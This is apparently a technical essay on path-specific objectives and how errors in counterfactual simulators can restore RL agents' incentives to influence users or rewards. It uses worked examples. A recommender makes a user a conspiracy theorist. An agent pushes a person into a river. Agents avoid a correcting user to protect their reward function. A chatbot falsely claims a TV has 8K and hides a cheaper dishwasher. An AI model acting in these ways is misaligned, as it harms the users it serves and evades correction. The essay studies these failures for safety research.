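# How errors in counterfactual simulators can restore incentives to influence people or rewards

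## How the objectives work and what the simulator must supply

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The reward usually depends on many things the agent can affect, and the designers may not want it to gain reward by influencing some of them, such as a user's political opinions, the market price of a share or the code that calculates the reward. One family of proposals computes the reward in a simulated world where these things keep the values they would have had without the agent's influence. If the simulation is right, the agent gains no reward by changing them in the real world. But the agent learns from the simulated reward even when the simulation is wrong, and some errors let it gain reward from the unwanted influence again.

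*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a recommender system that chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for clicks. Clicks depend on the posts and on the user's opinions, which the posts also change. Because the reward depends only on the number of clicks, the system can raise it either by finding posts that suit the user or by changing the user into someone who clicks more, or at least more predictably (people in a strong emotional state may be easier to predict).

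*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical example in which the reward is the user's rating at each moment. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that earns the system 100 points. The total is back to zero after two steps, so in any longer interaction the policy with the highest total reward is to show Bob conspiracy theories every time, although he would never have wanted that at the start.

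Penalizing the agent for making Bob a conspiracy theorist would address one known harm, but extending this approach requires someone to specify which opinions a user ought to have. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, argue that for some parts of the world, nobody can specify the desired outcomes well, or nobody should. People may not agree on how to rank the outcomes. Rewarding them may be illegal, since deliberately moving a market price can be market manipulation. Or the part in question may be the reward function itself, and an altered reward function may no longer penalize the alteration. They call such a part of the world "delicate state"; a plainer name is *protected variable*. They want an agent that has no reason to use the protected variable as a means to its goal, whichever way it might push the variable.

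### Reading an incentive off a diagram

Everitt and colleagues make "has no reason to" precise with a causal influence diagram, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. One kind of node stands for the agent's decision, another for its utility (the reward it maximises), and the rest for everything else in the model. An arrow means that one thing causally affects another, except that an arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides. The recommender's diagram has an arrow from posts to clicks and a second path from posts to opinions to clicks.

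A structural causal influence model makes the diagram quantitative. Each node except the decision gets a function that computes its value from the values of its parents, and background random variables represent whatever the model leaves out. Once a policy (a rule for choosing actions) fills the decision node, the modeller can answer counterfactual questions by setting a variable to some value, keeping the background randomness as it was, and recomputing everything downstream. These questions can also be nested, and the objectives described below all depend on a nested one: how many clicks would feed A get from a user whose opinions were those that feed B would have produced?

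Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provocative feed gets 8 clicks and a plain feed gets 4, but the provocative feed would get only 3 from a user whose opinions had stayed as the plain feed leaves them. A system that maximizes clicks would choose the provocative feed, and 5 of that feed's 8 clicks would come from the change in opinions.

An *instrumental control incentive* is the general form of this gap. There is such an incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

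$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_a} \mid \mathrm{pa}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}]$$

where $\mathrm{pa}$ is what the agent observes and $U_{X_a}$ is the utility when the agent acts as $\pi^*$ directs but $X$ takes the value it would have had under another action $a$. In the example, with the plain feed as $a$, the left side is 3 and the right side is 8.

Everitt and colleagues also prove a graphical criterion that is much easier to apply. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. In other words, the agent must be able to affect $X$, and $X$ must affect the reward. The path from posts through opinions to clicks meets this criterion.

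Saying that a diagram "admits" an incentive means only that some choice of functions for the nodes produces it, and other choices may not. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) therefore conclude in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can establish that an incentive is absent, but never that one is present. A diagram also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and it leaves out side effects. For example, if every good feed happened to change the user's opinions, but opinions had no effect on clicks, there would be no incentive to influence opinions, even though they would change.

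*MONA* (2025) applies the criterion to agents that optimise only for the current step, and shows that they have no control incentive over later states and rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has a control incentive over all of them. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward, MacDermott and colleagues define what it means for an agent to intend an outcome, and their definition turned out to have the same graphical criterion.

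### The path-specific objective

If the problem comes from one causal path, the designers can try to reward the agent only for effects that travel along the others. Farquhar and colleagues do this with the path-specific effect, a concept from Judea Pearl's work on causality. They divide the world into the protected variable $Z$ and the rest, $S$, then delete the arrows into $Z$ from both the agent's actions and $S$. The arrows from $S$ have to go because an action could otherwise affect $Z$ through $S$, as when a post persuades the user to join a forum and the forum changes the user's mind. The arrows out of $Z$ stay, so opinions still affect clicks. But the agent's actions can't change those opinions in this altered model, so by the graphical criterion there is no instrumental control incentive on $Z$.

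The cut leaves $Z$ without some of its usual causes, so its value has to come from somewhere else. The objective uses the value that $Z$ would have had under a default action $\bar a$. Apart from a constant that is the same for every action and so never affects the choice, the path-specific objective for an action $a$ is

$$U_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}$$

which is the utility of taking $a$ now and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards, while $Z$ runs as it would have run under $\bar a$. The policy $\pi$ is the one the agent currently expects its future self to follow. In the invented example, with the plain feed as the default, the provocative feed now scores 3 and the plain feed 4, and the ranking has flipped.

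Scoring one candidate action goes like this:

1. Choose a baseline, meaning the default action, policy or fixed state that will determine $Z$.
2. Predict $Z$ under that baseline for every future step that matters.
3. Impute the prediction: write it into the simulation in place of whatever the candidate action would have done to $Z$.
4. Roll out the rest. Simulate $S$ under the candidate action and the later policy, and let $S$ respond to the imputed $Z$.
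5. Add up the reward that the simulated $S$ and the imputed $Z$ produce together.

The simulator is the model, learned or hand-built, that carries out steps 2 to 5. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that the incentive is absent in the cut diagram, because a successfully trained agent is optimal under that diagram. The causal links that the diagram cuts still exist in the real world, so the user's real opinions may well change, but that change does not affect the score.

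Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, contrast path-specific objectives with an impact measure, which penalises the agent for moving a user's preferences away from where they would otherwise have been. That penalty gives the agent an incentive to hold the preferences in place, so it might keep the user from developing new interests. A path-specific objective does not reward the agent for either changing or preserving the preferences.

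### Three baselines

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the imputed value, and they consider the policy baseline the most principled. The designers pick a policy they trust, predict how $Z$ would evolve under it, and impute the result. For a recommender, the trusted policy could show topics at random. This works if the designers can simulate the full system well enough to infer how the counterfactual one would have evolved, which is difficult.

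A state baseline replaces the policy with a rule for how $Z$ tends to change from one state to the next, such as a user's preference for their favourite topic growing slightly at every step. It suits variables whose natural drift the designers already understand.

The fixed-state baseline is the simplest. It imputes the value $Z$ has now, or had at the start, and needs only a record of $Z$ and some reason to expect little change. But it can go badly wrong. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers record his state. The best policy under that baseline is to keep feeding him conspiracy theories permanently, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. A better simulator would not help, because the problem is the choice of baseline.

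In all three cases, the imputed value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. If the designers drew it from the actual dynamics under the agent's own policy, they would recover the ordinary reinforcement learning objective, with the path through $Z$ intact. Farquhar and colleagues add that the value should not depend on the policy under training either, because the standard convergence proofs would not apply if it did.

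### Barging, with a correct simulator

One of their examples is small enough to work by hand. An agent has to reach an ice-cream cone. If it takes the long route, the cone melts before it arrives and the reward is 1. The short route would give 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. The agent can push the person into the water.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
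| Long way | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
| Short way | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | person goes into the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. If the person's position is the protected variable and the objective uses the fixed-state baseline, the simulation keeps the person on the path whatever the agent does. Barging and then taking the short way now scores 0, because the simulated person is still there. The long way scores 1, so the agent takes it.

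(Strictly, barging first and then going the long way also scores 1. Any small cost of delay breaks the tie in favour of setting off at once. But the tie is a reminder that the objective only makes barging useless to the agent. It does not count it as a harm.)

The agent still responds to where the person actually is. If the person falls in for some other reason, the next decision starts from the new situation, the baseline value is now "in the river", and the short way gives a reward of 10. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that takes a random action a tenth of the time. It occasionally barges by accident and then deliberately takes the short way, and its average return was 1.43, compared with 1 for the version without random actions. They also scored every agent with a penalty of 11 for barging, which was not used in training. On that measure, the ordinary agent gets −1,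 the path-specific agent gets 1, and the one that takes random actions gets 0.9.

The method does not settle whether such accidents matter. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable *stable* if actions with no motive to change it are unlikely to do harm, and they claim safety only for stable variables. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure in the right places, but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. People standing next to rivers may be a poor example of a stable variable.

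### Three related designs

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals fit the same scheme. In two of them, the protected variable is the reward function. A gridworld from the reward-tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues illustrates how these two work. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two tiles hold the reward parameters, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and each parameter toggles between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on its tile. The user wants only diamonds. The parameters wrongly reward rocks at the start, but a visit to the user corrects them. An ordinary agent that plans well sets both parameters to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

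Current-reward-function optimisation judges simulated future states by the reward function in force now. In the scheme this is a fixed-state baseline, and changing the later reward function cannot raise the current score. But the later reward function will steer the agent's later actions. A version of the agent that plans for this has a reason to protect its present reward function, so in the gridworld it avoids the user and gathers rocks. A version that plans as if its present reward function would steer all its later actions has no such reason, so it neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended. The claim about this second version assumes that the reward function does not itself affect the rest of the world and that the reward depends only on the state of the rest of the world. The simulator's task is fairly easy because it must predict future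 states but not future reward functions.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) implements a version of this idea and bounds the harm that estimation errors can do. For each new piece of experience, the agent forecasts two short training runs, one that includes it and one that does not. The agent scores both resulting policies with a frozen copy of its current estimate of future reward, and keeps the experience only if including it does not lower the score. If the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true return for both policies, accepting the experience leaves the agent at most $2\varepsilon$ worse off than rejecting it. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot-control tasks, the method performed about as well as an agent that learned from the true reward. However, it needs an initial set of examples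 free of reward hacking. In most of these tests the scoring also used the environment's true dynamics, so the experiments largely did not test the hardest part of a simulator, which is modeling those dynamics.

A counterfactual reward function is the one the agent would have ended up with if a fixed, safe policy had acted in its place. The agent is then rewarded for its real states according to that function. In the gridworld, a safe policy might walk to the user and stay there. The user would then correct the parameters, so the agent plans for diamonds. This policy baseline requires much more from the simulator, which must predict how the user would have responded to a policy that never ran. Everitt and colleagues think an agent can learn to do this if the same stable mechanisms govern the user's updates in both the real and counterfactual cases. The agent may still have an incentive to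 make the actual reward function a better guide to the counterfactual one. This is often welcome, but they mention that an agent seeking information could go as far as forcefully interrogating the user.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes decoupled approval, which replaces the computed reward with a supervisor's judgement. At each step the agent samples two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer. If the action it carries out tampers with the feedback, the gain goes to the action it asked about, so tampering earns no systematic credit, provided the corruption affects all questions alike. Farquhar and colleagues class this as a policy baseline in which the baseline action is a fresh sample from the agent's own policy. The method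 needs no simulation, but the supervisor must know the environment well enough to forecast an action's long-run consequences and judge it by them.

### What the simulator must get right

For the designs that do simulate, the steps of the calculation leave three separate things to predict.

1. The imputed value itself, that is, what the protected variable would have been under the baseline. In the barging example this is trivial: the person would still be on the path. With a recommender it is harder. Everitt and colleagues propose paying the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts, and they warn that this model must predict the *original* user. If it has learned from people whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, those changes are part of its predictions. They suggest training it on how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone.
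2. The response of everything else to that value. With the person on the path, the short way must stay blocked in the simulation, including after the agent has barged. With the user's opinions as they were, the simulated user must react to a provocative feed as that user would, and not as the person the feed would have created.
3. The reward of the resulting combination. The simulation pairs the effects of one action with a protected variable that belongs to another, and the real world may never produce that pair. An agent that has just shoved somebody into a river, with the same person still standing on the path, is a state no one will ever observe. The objective needs a number for it anyway.

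## When an error restores an incentive and when it only worsens the result

That number will often be wrong, and so may the imputed value and everything the simulator derives from it. Whether a mistake matters depends on what it does to the ranking of the agent's options. Let $V(a)$ be the true path-specific score of an action $a$, meaning the score a perfect simulator would give it, and let $e(a)$ be the actual simulator's error on that action. The agent learns from the sum:

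$$\hat V(a) = V(a) + e(a)$$

Now let $m$ be an action that influences the protected variable and $b$ the best action that leaves it alone. The agent prefers $m$ when $\hat V(m) > \hat V(b)$, which rearranges to

$$e(m) - e(b) > V(b) - V(m).$$

The right side is the margin by which $b$ ought to win. The left side is how much more the simulator overrates $m$ than $b$. An error of the same size on every action cancels out, however large it is. (If the right side is negative, $m$ wins even with a perfect simulator. A feed can suit a user so well that it would be the best choice for them with their opinions unchanged, and the objective allows the agent to show it even if it also happens to change those opinions.)

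In the invented feed example, the plain feed has a true score of 4 and the provocative feed 3, so an error of more than 1 click in favour of the provocative feed reverses the ranking. Suppose the simulator gives the provocative feed 4.5. It might have overestimated how many clicks bright thumbnails attract, if the provocative feed happens to use them. Or it might have failed to hold the user's opinions completely constant. The change in opinions is worth 5 clicks, so a simulator that includes 30% of that effect adds the same 1.5 to the score.

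The agent shows the same feed in both cases, and the user's opinions change by the same amount, but only the leak rewards the agent for changing them. If several provocative feeds were available, an agent trained on the leaky simulator would favour the one that changes opinions most, while an agent trained on the other simulator would favour the one with the brightest thumbnails. The leak doesn't have to be large. A simulator that removes three quarters of the effect of changed opinions still gives the provocative feed 4.25, which is enough for the agent to choose it.

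### A test for a restored incentive

The two mistakes differ in whether $m$'s computed score would fall if $m$ kept its other effects but left the protected variable alone. The provocative feed would still score 4.5 with the thumbnail error, but its score would fall to 3 with the leak. A fall means that the agent is rewarded for the influence itself, and the size of the fall is the size of the restored incentive. If the score would rise instead, the agent has a reason to keep the protected variable from changing, much as it would under an impact measure.

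"Other effects" here means effects that do not run through the protected variable in the real world. The simulator can't be relied on to identify them, because it may have the causal structure wrong. Otherwise, the comparison is the same one that defines an instrumental control incentive, applied to the score the simulator actually computes.

The inequality determines whether the agent chooses $m$, and the test determines whether influence is part of the reason. The two can give different results because a restored incentive may be too weak to change any choice, and an agent may choose an influencing action even when no incentive has been restored.

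### Breaking the barging example

The barging example is small enough that we can introduce errors into it deliberately. With a correct simulator, the long way scores 1 and the short way scores 0, though the short way would score 10 if the person were out of the way.

Suppose the simulator wrongly gives 2 points for taking the blocked short path and ends the episode there. The agent tries the short path and gets nowhere. Its next decision starts from the same situation, so it tries again, and it never collects the 1 point it could have had by going around. But it has no reason to push the person, because the simulated person stays on the path after a push and the short path scores 2 either way.

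A much larger error is just as harmless to the person. If the simulator wrongly places them in the river from the start, the short path scores 10. The agent again walks up to a path that is actually blocked. Pushing the person would again add nothing to the score, because the simulated path is already clear.

Now suppose that the simulator gets every reward right but fails, with probability $q$, to hold the person in place after a push. The plan "push, then take the short path" scores $10q$, against 1 for the long way, so it wins when $q$ is above 0.1. That might sound like a comfortable margin, but a sensible agent looks before it walks. If the simulated person is still on the path after the push, the agent can fall back on the long way and collect 1. This plan scores

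$$10q + 1\cdot(1-q) = 1 + 9q,$$

which beats 1 for any $q$ above zero. If pushing costs nothing, a leak of one in a million is enough. If the extra step costs $c$, the plan scores $1 + 9q - c$ and wins when $q > c/9$. At a cost of 0.1, that is a leak of about 1.1%.

The plan with the fallback is the relevant one for a trained agent, because the path-specific objective scores the present action on the assumption that the agent will follow its expected later policy, and a good later policy depends on where the person is. An agent that plans well therefore starts barging at a smaller leak than one that commits in advance.

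The next table shows each fault with a penalty of 0.1 for the extra step. The test is in the fourth column, which gives the score the plan in the third column would get if the push had moved nobody.

| Fault in the simulator | Best score without a push | Best score with a push | Same plan, push moves nobody | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Takes the long way |
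| Blocked short path scores 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | Walks up to the blocked path |
| Person wrongly placed in the river | 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | Walks up to the blocked path |
| Leak with $q = 0.005$ | 1 | 0.945 | 0.9 | Takes the long way |
| Leak with $q = 0.05$ | 1 | 1.35 | 0.9 | Pushes the person |

Only the leaks restore an incentive. At $q = 0.005$, influence earns 0.045, which doesn't make up for the reward lost by taking the extra step, though a larger reward for the ice cream could make influence worthwhile. The size of an error is a poor guide to the danger, because an error of 10 points doesn't put the person in the river but an error of 0.45 does.

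The real reward is also a poor guide to whether a fault is harmful. At $q = 0.05$, the barging plan's simulated value is only 1.35. But the real person falls in for certain, and under the fixed-state baseline the next decision starts from there, so the agent then collects the full 10. A designer watching the real reward would see it rise from 1 to about 10 under the harmful fault and fall to 0 under the harmless ones.

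### Where the incentive can appear

People who disagree about whether an inaccurate simulator restores an incentive are often looking for it in different places. Some look at the agent's causal model, some at the expected learning update (the average change that training makes to the agent's policy), and others at the resulting behaviour.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that estimates of path-specific effects will sometimes be inaccurate. They maintain that all their ways of estimating the imputed value still remove the instrumental control incentive, because the resulting causal models contain no directed path from the action to the protected variable. Two of the barging faults support this claim. Misjudging the reward of the blocked path, or misplacing the person from the start, makes the agent worse at its task without giving it a reason to push.

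The claim by Farquhar and colleagues is correct despite the leak, because it requires that the imputed value depend on nothing downstream of the action. A simulated person who sometimes moves when pushed violates this condition by creating a directed path from the action to the protected variable. A program that overwrites the person's position with a fixed value at every step meets the condition, but a neural network that has learned to predict the person staying put may not, even if it nearly always makes that prediction.

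With decoupled approval, the learning update can differ from the causal structure. Tampering can still change the feedback, but on average the update does not reinforce tampering, as long as the corruption affects the feedback on every question equally.

The update can also leave in place an incentive designers meant to remove. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike proposed moving recommender systems to a different environment at every step, so that a system does not benefit from the changes it has just made to its users. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the systems return to the same environments after a fixed number of steps, so the method weakens the incentive but does not remove it.

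Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with a simulated recommender shows that behaviour can differ from both. The simulation, which they took from Krueger and colleagues, has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users become slightly more interested in whatever they see. Small neural networks learn to predict which articles users will click, and every ten steps copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst. Farquhar and colleagues calculated these scores using imputed preferences instead of the real ones. They protected users' preferences but not their loyalty, because they think it is fine to win loyalty through good service.

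Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three baselines reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and no appreciable change in loyalty. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. This modestly supports the claim about inaccurate estimates. The fixed-state baseline imputes preferences that never change, which is a bad prediction when even random recommendations cause some drift, but it worked nearly as well as the more principled baseline. However, the click rule was known exactly, so the experiment tested errors in the imputed value, not errors in how users respond to it.

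Preferences still drifted under every method. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people the same topics, and in this simulation that is enough to change their preferences. Moving the systems between environments slowed the drift at first, but it also made their predictions more accurate, which eventually led to more drift.

### Simulated hindsight

Work on chatbots offers a separate argument for tolerating errors. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and training favours the kind they preferred. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that a rating given at the end of a conversation often depends on a prediction. A customer who has just asked which television to buy is satisfied if they expect to like the recommended one, so the chatbot can raise the rating by raising that expectation.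 The protected variable here is the customer's prediction of how the purchase will turn out.

Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating. The customer talks to the chatbot and makes a choice, a world model simulates the outcome, and an evaluator then gives feedback. In their notation, the conversation leaves the customer in an internal state $z^H$. An immediate rating averages the customer's utility over their own belief about the world, $b^H(s \mid z^H)$, which the chatbot has influenced. The hindsight rating averages it over the world model's belief, $P^W(s \mid z^W)$, where $z^W$ is that model's internal state. The customer's state of mind still affects what they buy, but it no longer affects the forecast of how well the purchase works out.

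The world model can be wrong, and it can even be the chatbot's own. Liang and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the incentive, because the errors are independent of what the chatbot told the customer. In terms of the inequality, an honest and a dishonest answer that lead to the same purchase have the same error, so $e(m) - e(b)$ is zero and the error can't favour dishonesty. They argue for this but don't prove it. The theorem they prove concerns the error from stopping the simulation after $N$ steps, which shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^{N+1}$ for a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. It doesn't bound errors in the simulated outcomes.

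They tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each task, the chatbot could see the price and eight features of three options, and the customer had to ask about them. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two fairly small open models from Meta. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B played both the customer and the world model. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons. The true utility of a conversation was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the feature they required. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price they paid, so the best purchase scored 1.

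These are the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, trained with the standard algorithm PPO. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, 70B world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, chatbot's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced a chatbot that customers rated almost perfectly but that usually sold them the wrong thing. In one example, from chatbots trained with a second algorithm (DPO), a customer needed 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a \$1,010 television and said it had 8K, although the product data did not specify the resolution. The one trained on hindsight feedback recommended a \$1,438 television that did have 8K.

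The last row of the table is the most relevant to errors. The smaller world model simulated outcomes less accurately, but true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, a drop not much larger than the reported uncertainty. If errors in the world model had restored the incentive to mislead, utility should have fallen back towards −0.71.

Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with 200 people across ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained on hindsight. Participants rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirement, then rated it again and could return the product. The first ratings were similar, at 3.74 out of 5 for immediate feedback and 3.69 for hindsight. After participants learned the outcome, the immediate-feedback rating fell to 2.65, while the hindsight rating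 was 3.71. True utility was −0.16 with immediate feedback and 0.43 with hindsight, and 64% of buyers in the immediate-feedback group regretted their purchase, compared with 23% in the hindsight group. This is good evidence that the hindsight-trained chatbot served real people better. It is weaker evidence about simulator errors, because the participants learned the correct outcome.

### Does the simulator read the chatbot's answer?

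The independence argument holds only if the world model's input excludes what the chatbot said. Liang and colleagues note that a language model used as the world model can meet this condition if the developers leave the conversation out of its prompt. But the reward in their experiments depends on more than the world model's forecast. The same Llama-3.1-70B also chooses the product and gives the feedback, with the conversation as input for both. In their example feedback prompt, the model is given the full conversations with two shops and has to choose the more satisfactory service. In their pseudocode, the chatbot's answer is the customer's first observation, which is an input to the function that produces the next state.

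Some of this is unavoidable, because the customer has to read the answer to act on it. But an evaluator who has read a confident sales pitch may rate the same disappointing television higher than one who hasn't. The error would then depend on the chatbot's wording, and $e(m) - e(b)$ would no longer be zero. Liang and colleagues checked the simulated customer against people in ten scenarios with 30 participants each. Its preferred shop matched the majority's every time, and its purchases matched in 95% of cases. The simulated customer is therefore realistic, but this doesn't rule out the error, since real customers are susceptible to sales pitches too.

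An error in the world model can reward deception even if the world model never sees the conversation, because the chatbot influences which product the customer buys. Suppose the world model wrongly treats a certain cheap television as having 8K resolution. The chatbot can earn a good rating by getting customers to buy that television, most easily by telling them it has 8K. The error is the same for every conversation that ends in this purchase, but the lie makes the purchase more likely. Liang and colleagues deliberately let the customer's beliefs affect the reward through what the customer does, so their argument doesn't exclude this case. Their results with the weaker world model suggest that such errors were not common or consistent enough to undermine the training. However, the outcome in these tasks depended largely on whether one product had one feature. They acknowledge that a simple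 simulation may not capture longer, multi-stage processes, where one would expect more errors.

One of their failure cases is close to an example of a restored incentive. A customer wanted an affordable dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at \$950 and \$770. The chatbot, trained on hindsight, mentioned only the \$950 model and said it was the only one that met the requirement. The customer bought it, for a true utility of 770/950, or about 0.81. The simulated hindsight in this version was partial. It covered only the product the customer had bought, so the evaluator would learn that the racks were adjustable but not that a cheaper model also had them.

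Under this test, if the chatbot had not influenced the customer's beliefs about the alternatives, a customer who knew about the \$770 dishwasher would probably have rated the service lower. Liang and colleagues attribute the failure to the missing observations and warn that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices. A single conversation can't show that training caused the chatbot's omission, but the omission is what one would expect from training with a simulator that is accurate about everything it covers but leaves something out.

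### Behaving as if it were manipulating

Armstrong and Gorman raise a more general objection, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. When the protected variable shares information with the utility, an agent may systematically influence that variable even without a formal incentive to do so. The agent can behave just as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

In another version of the barging example, suppose the simulator learned from recordings in which the short way always opened just after a splash, so it predicts the reward from the splash instead of from the person's position. When the designers hold the simulated person on the path, the push still produces a simulated splash, and the short way scores 10. No arrow in the simulator's model runs from the push to the person's position, so by the graphical criterion, the agent has no incentive to control that position, but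 it barges anyway. The test catches this fault because in the real world the splash comes from the person falling in. A push that left them on the path would make no splash, and the score would fall to 0.

A provocative feed might change a user's opinions and also teach them the slang of a political movement. If the two always occur together in the data, a simulator may learn to predict clicks from the slang the user knows. Holding the user's opinions fixed then doesn't change the prediction, and the provocative feed still scores 8 clicks. A feed that taught the slang without changing opinions would also score 8, so this error also passes the test and restores no incentive. But if no such feed exists, the agent will show the same posts as an agent that was trying to change the user's opinions.

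Farquhar and colleagues relate this problem to stability, their requirement that unmotivated actions be unlikely to do harm. Treating it this way seems too generous to the method. A puzzle box is stable because random handling rarely opens it, but an agent following a reliable proxy does not act at random. It selects the actions a manipulator would select, and gets better at selecting them as it learns. Farquhar and colleagues write that nothing manipulable is stable under every possible behaviour, and a manipulable variable is least likely to be stable under this one.

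## When the imputed value depends on the agent's own actions

In the splash and slang examples, the designers hold the protected variable at the right value, but the agent's influence bypasses it through a proxy. The imputed value itself can also depend on the agent's actions. Farquhar and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the value not depend on anything downstream of the action, but designers can easily violate this requirement by accident. They may roll the baseline forward from a state the agent has already changed, or refit a preference or reward model on people the agent has influenced. The agent may also influence the simulator itself.

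### Cats and pandas

Koen Holtman gave a small example in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's objection. A recommender picks five posts to offer in turn, and at each one the user either clicks or leaves the site. The user clicks a cat post with probability 0.5 and a panda post with probability 0.4. But one panda click gives the user a taste for pandas, and they click every panda post after that.

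If the agent counts real clicks, five panda posts are best. With probability 0.4 the user clicks the first one and then all the others, for an expected total of 0.4 × 5 = 2. If the simulation freezes the user's original opinions, every panda post has a click probability of 0.4, and the best plan is five cat posts:

$$0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125 \approx 0.969$$

The agent gives up about half the clicks and has no reason to create panda enthusiasts.

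Holtman's example has no refresh, so what follows is an addition to it. Suppose that after post $k$ the simulation replaces the original opinions with those the user would have by then, and uses the new snapshot for the remaining posts. A panda click before the refresh now pays off after it. Since a panda post is more likely than a cat post to lose the user, the best plan leaves it as late as possible, with $k-1$ cat posts first and pandas from post $k$ onwards. Its score is

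$$(1 - 0.5^{k-1}) + 0.5^{k-1} \times 0.4 \times (6-k).$$

The first term is the expected number of cat clicks. The second multiplies the chance that the user reaches post $k$, the chance that they click it, and the number of panda clicks that doing so secures.

| Refresh after post | Best plan | Expected clicks | Same plan, panda click changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 pandas | 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 | 0.660 |
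| 2 | 1 cat, 4 pandas | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 4 = 1.3 | 0.825 |
| 3 | 2 cats, 3 pandas | 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4 × 3 = 1.05 | 0.906 |
| 4 | 3 cats, 2 pandas | 0.875 + 0.125 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.975 | 0.945 |
| Never | 5 cats | 0.969 | 0.969 |

The last column shows the results of the test for a restored incentive. The score falls in every row with a refresh, by 1.34 clicks when the refresh comes after the first post and by 0.03 when it comes after the fourth. Even the 0.03-click incentive changes the plan, because 0.975 is still higher than 0.969.

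The simulator's click predictions are all correct here. A real user offered one cat post and then four panda posts would click 1.3 times on average, as the simulator predicts, so designers who checked its predictions against real clicks would find nothing wrong. Its only mistake is to treat opinions that the agent has changed as if they were the user's own.

A state baseline can go wrong in the same way. The rule for how opinions drift should start from the situation at the moment of decision. Suppose a programmer instead applies the rule step by step, each time using the surroundings that the candidate action has produced. If a post persuades the user to join a forum, and the rule makes forum members' opinions drift faster, the imputed opinions depend on the post.

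Designers can still update the snapshot between decisions by having the agent record the user's actual opinions before each choice, as long as each simulation keeps the same snapshot to the end. But the agent then has a slightly different objective at each decision, and it may plan for these changes.

### Agents that foresee a change of objective

Everitt and colleagues analyse this problem for current-reward-function optimisation. At time $k$, the agent maximises

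$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\,\Theta_k)$$

where $S_t$ is the state at time $t$, $m$ is the last step, and $\Theta_k$ holds the parameters of the reward function in force at time $k$. One step later, it will use $\Theta_{k+1}$ instead. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, an agent that foresaw such a change avoided the user to protect its reward function, while one that ignored it did not.

The panda example shows the difference if we treat the user's opinions as the reward function. Suppose the agent updates its snapshot before every post, and one unusually good panda post has the same click probability as a cat post, 0.5. An agent that ignores the coming updates is indifferent between opening with this post or a cat post, because it plans to show four cat posts afterwards either way, for a score of 0.969. An agent that foresees the updates knows that it will switch to pandas after a panda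 click. Under the user's current opinions, four ordinary panda posts are worth only 0.65 clicks, while four cat posts are worth 0.94. Opening with the panda post therefore scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65, or about 0.82, so the agent avoids it to keep the user's tastes as they are.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that a foreseeing agent's only possible instrumental goal for its reward function is to preserve the current one, and that an ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function. The conclusion about foreseeing agents requires all three assumptions below, while the one about ignoring agents requires only the first two.

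| Assumption | Meaning | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions | The agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate |
| State-based | The reward at a given time depends on the state, and not on the reward parameters in force at that time | The reward function can pay directly for its own replacement |
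| Uninformative | The reward functions carry no information about how the state will change | A foreseeing agent modifies its reward function to learn something from the user's reaction |

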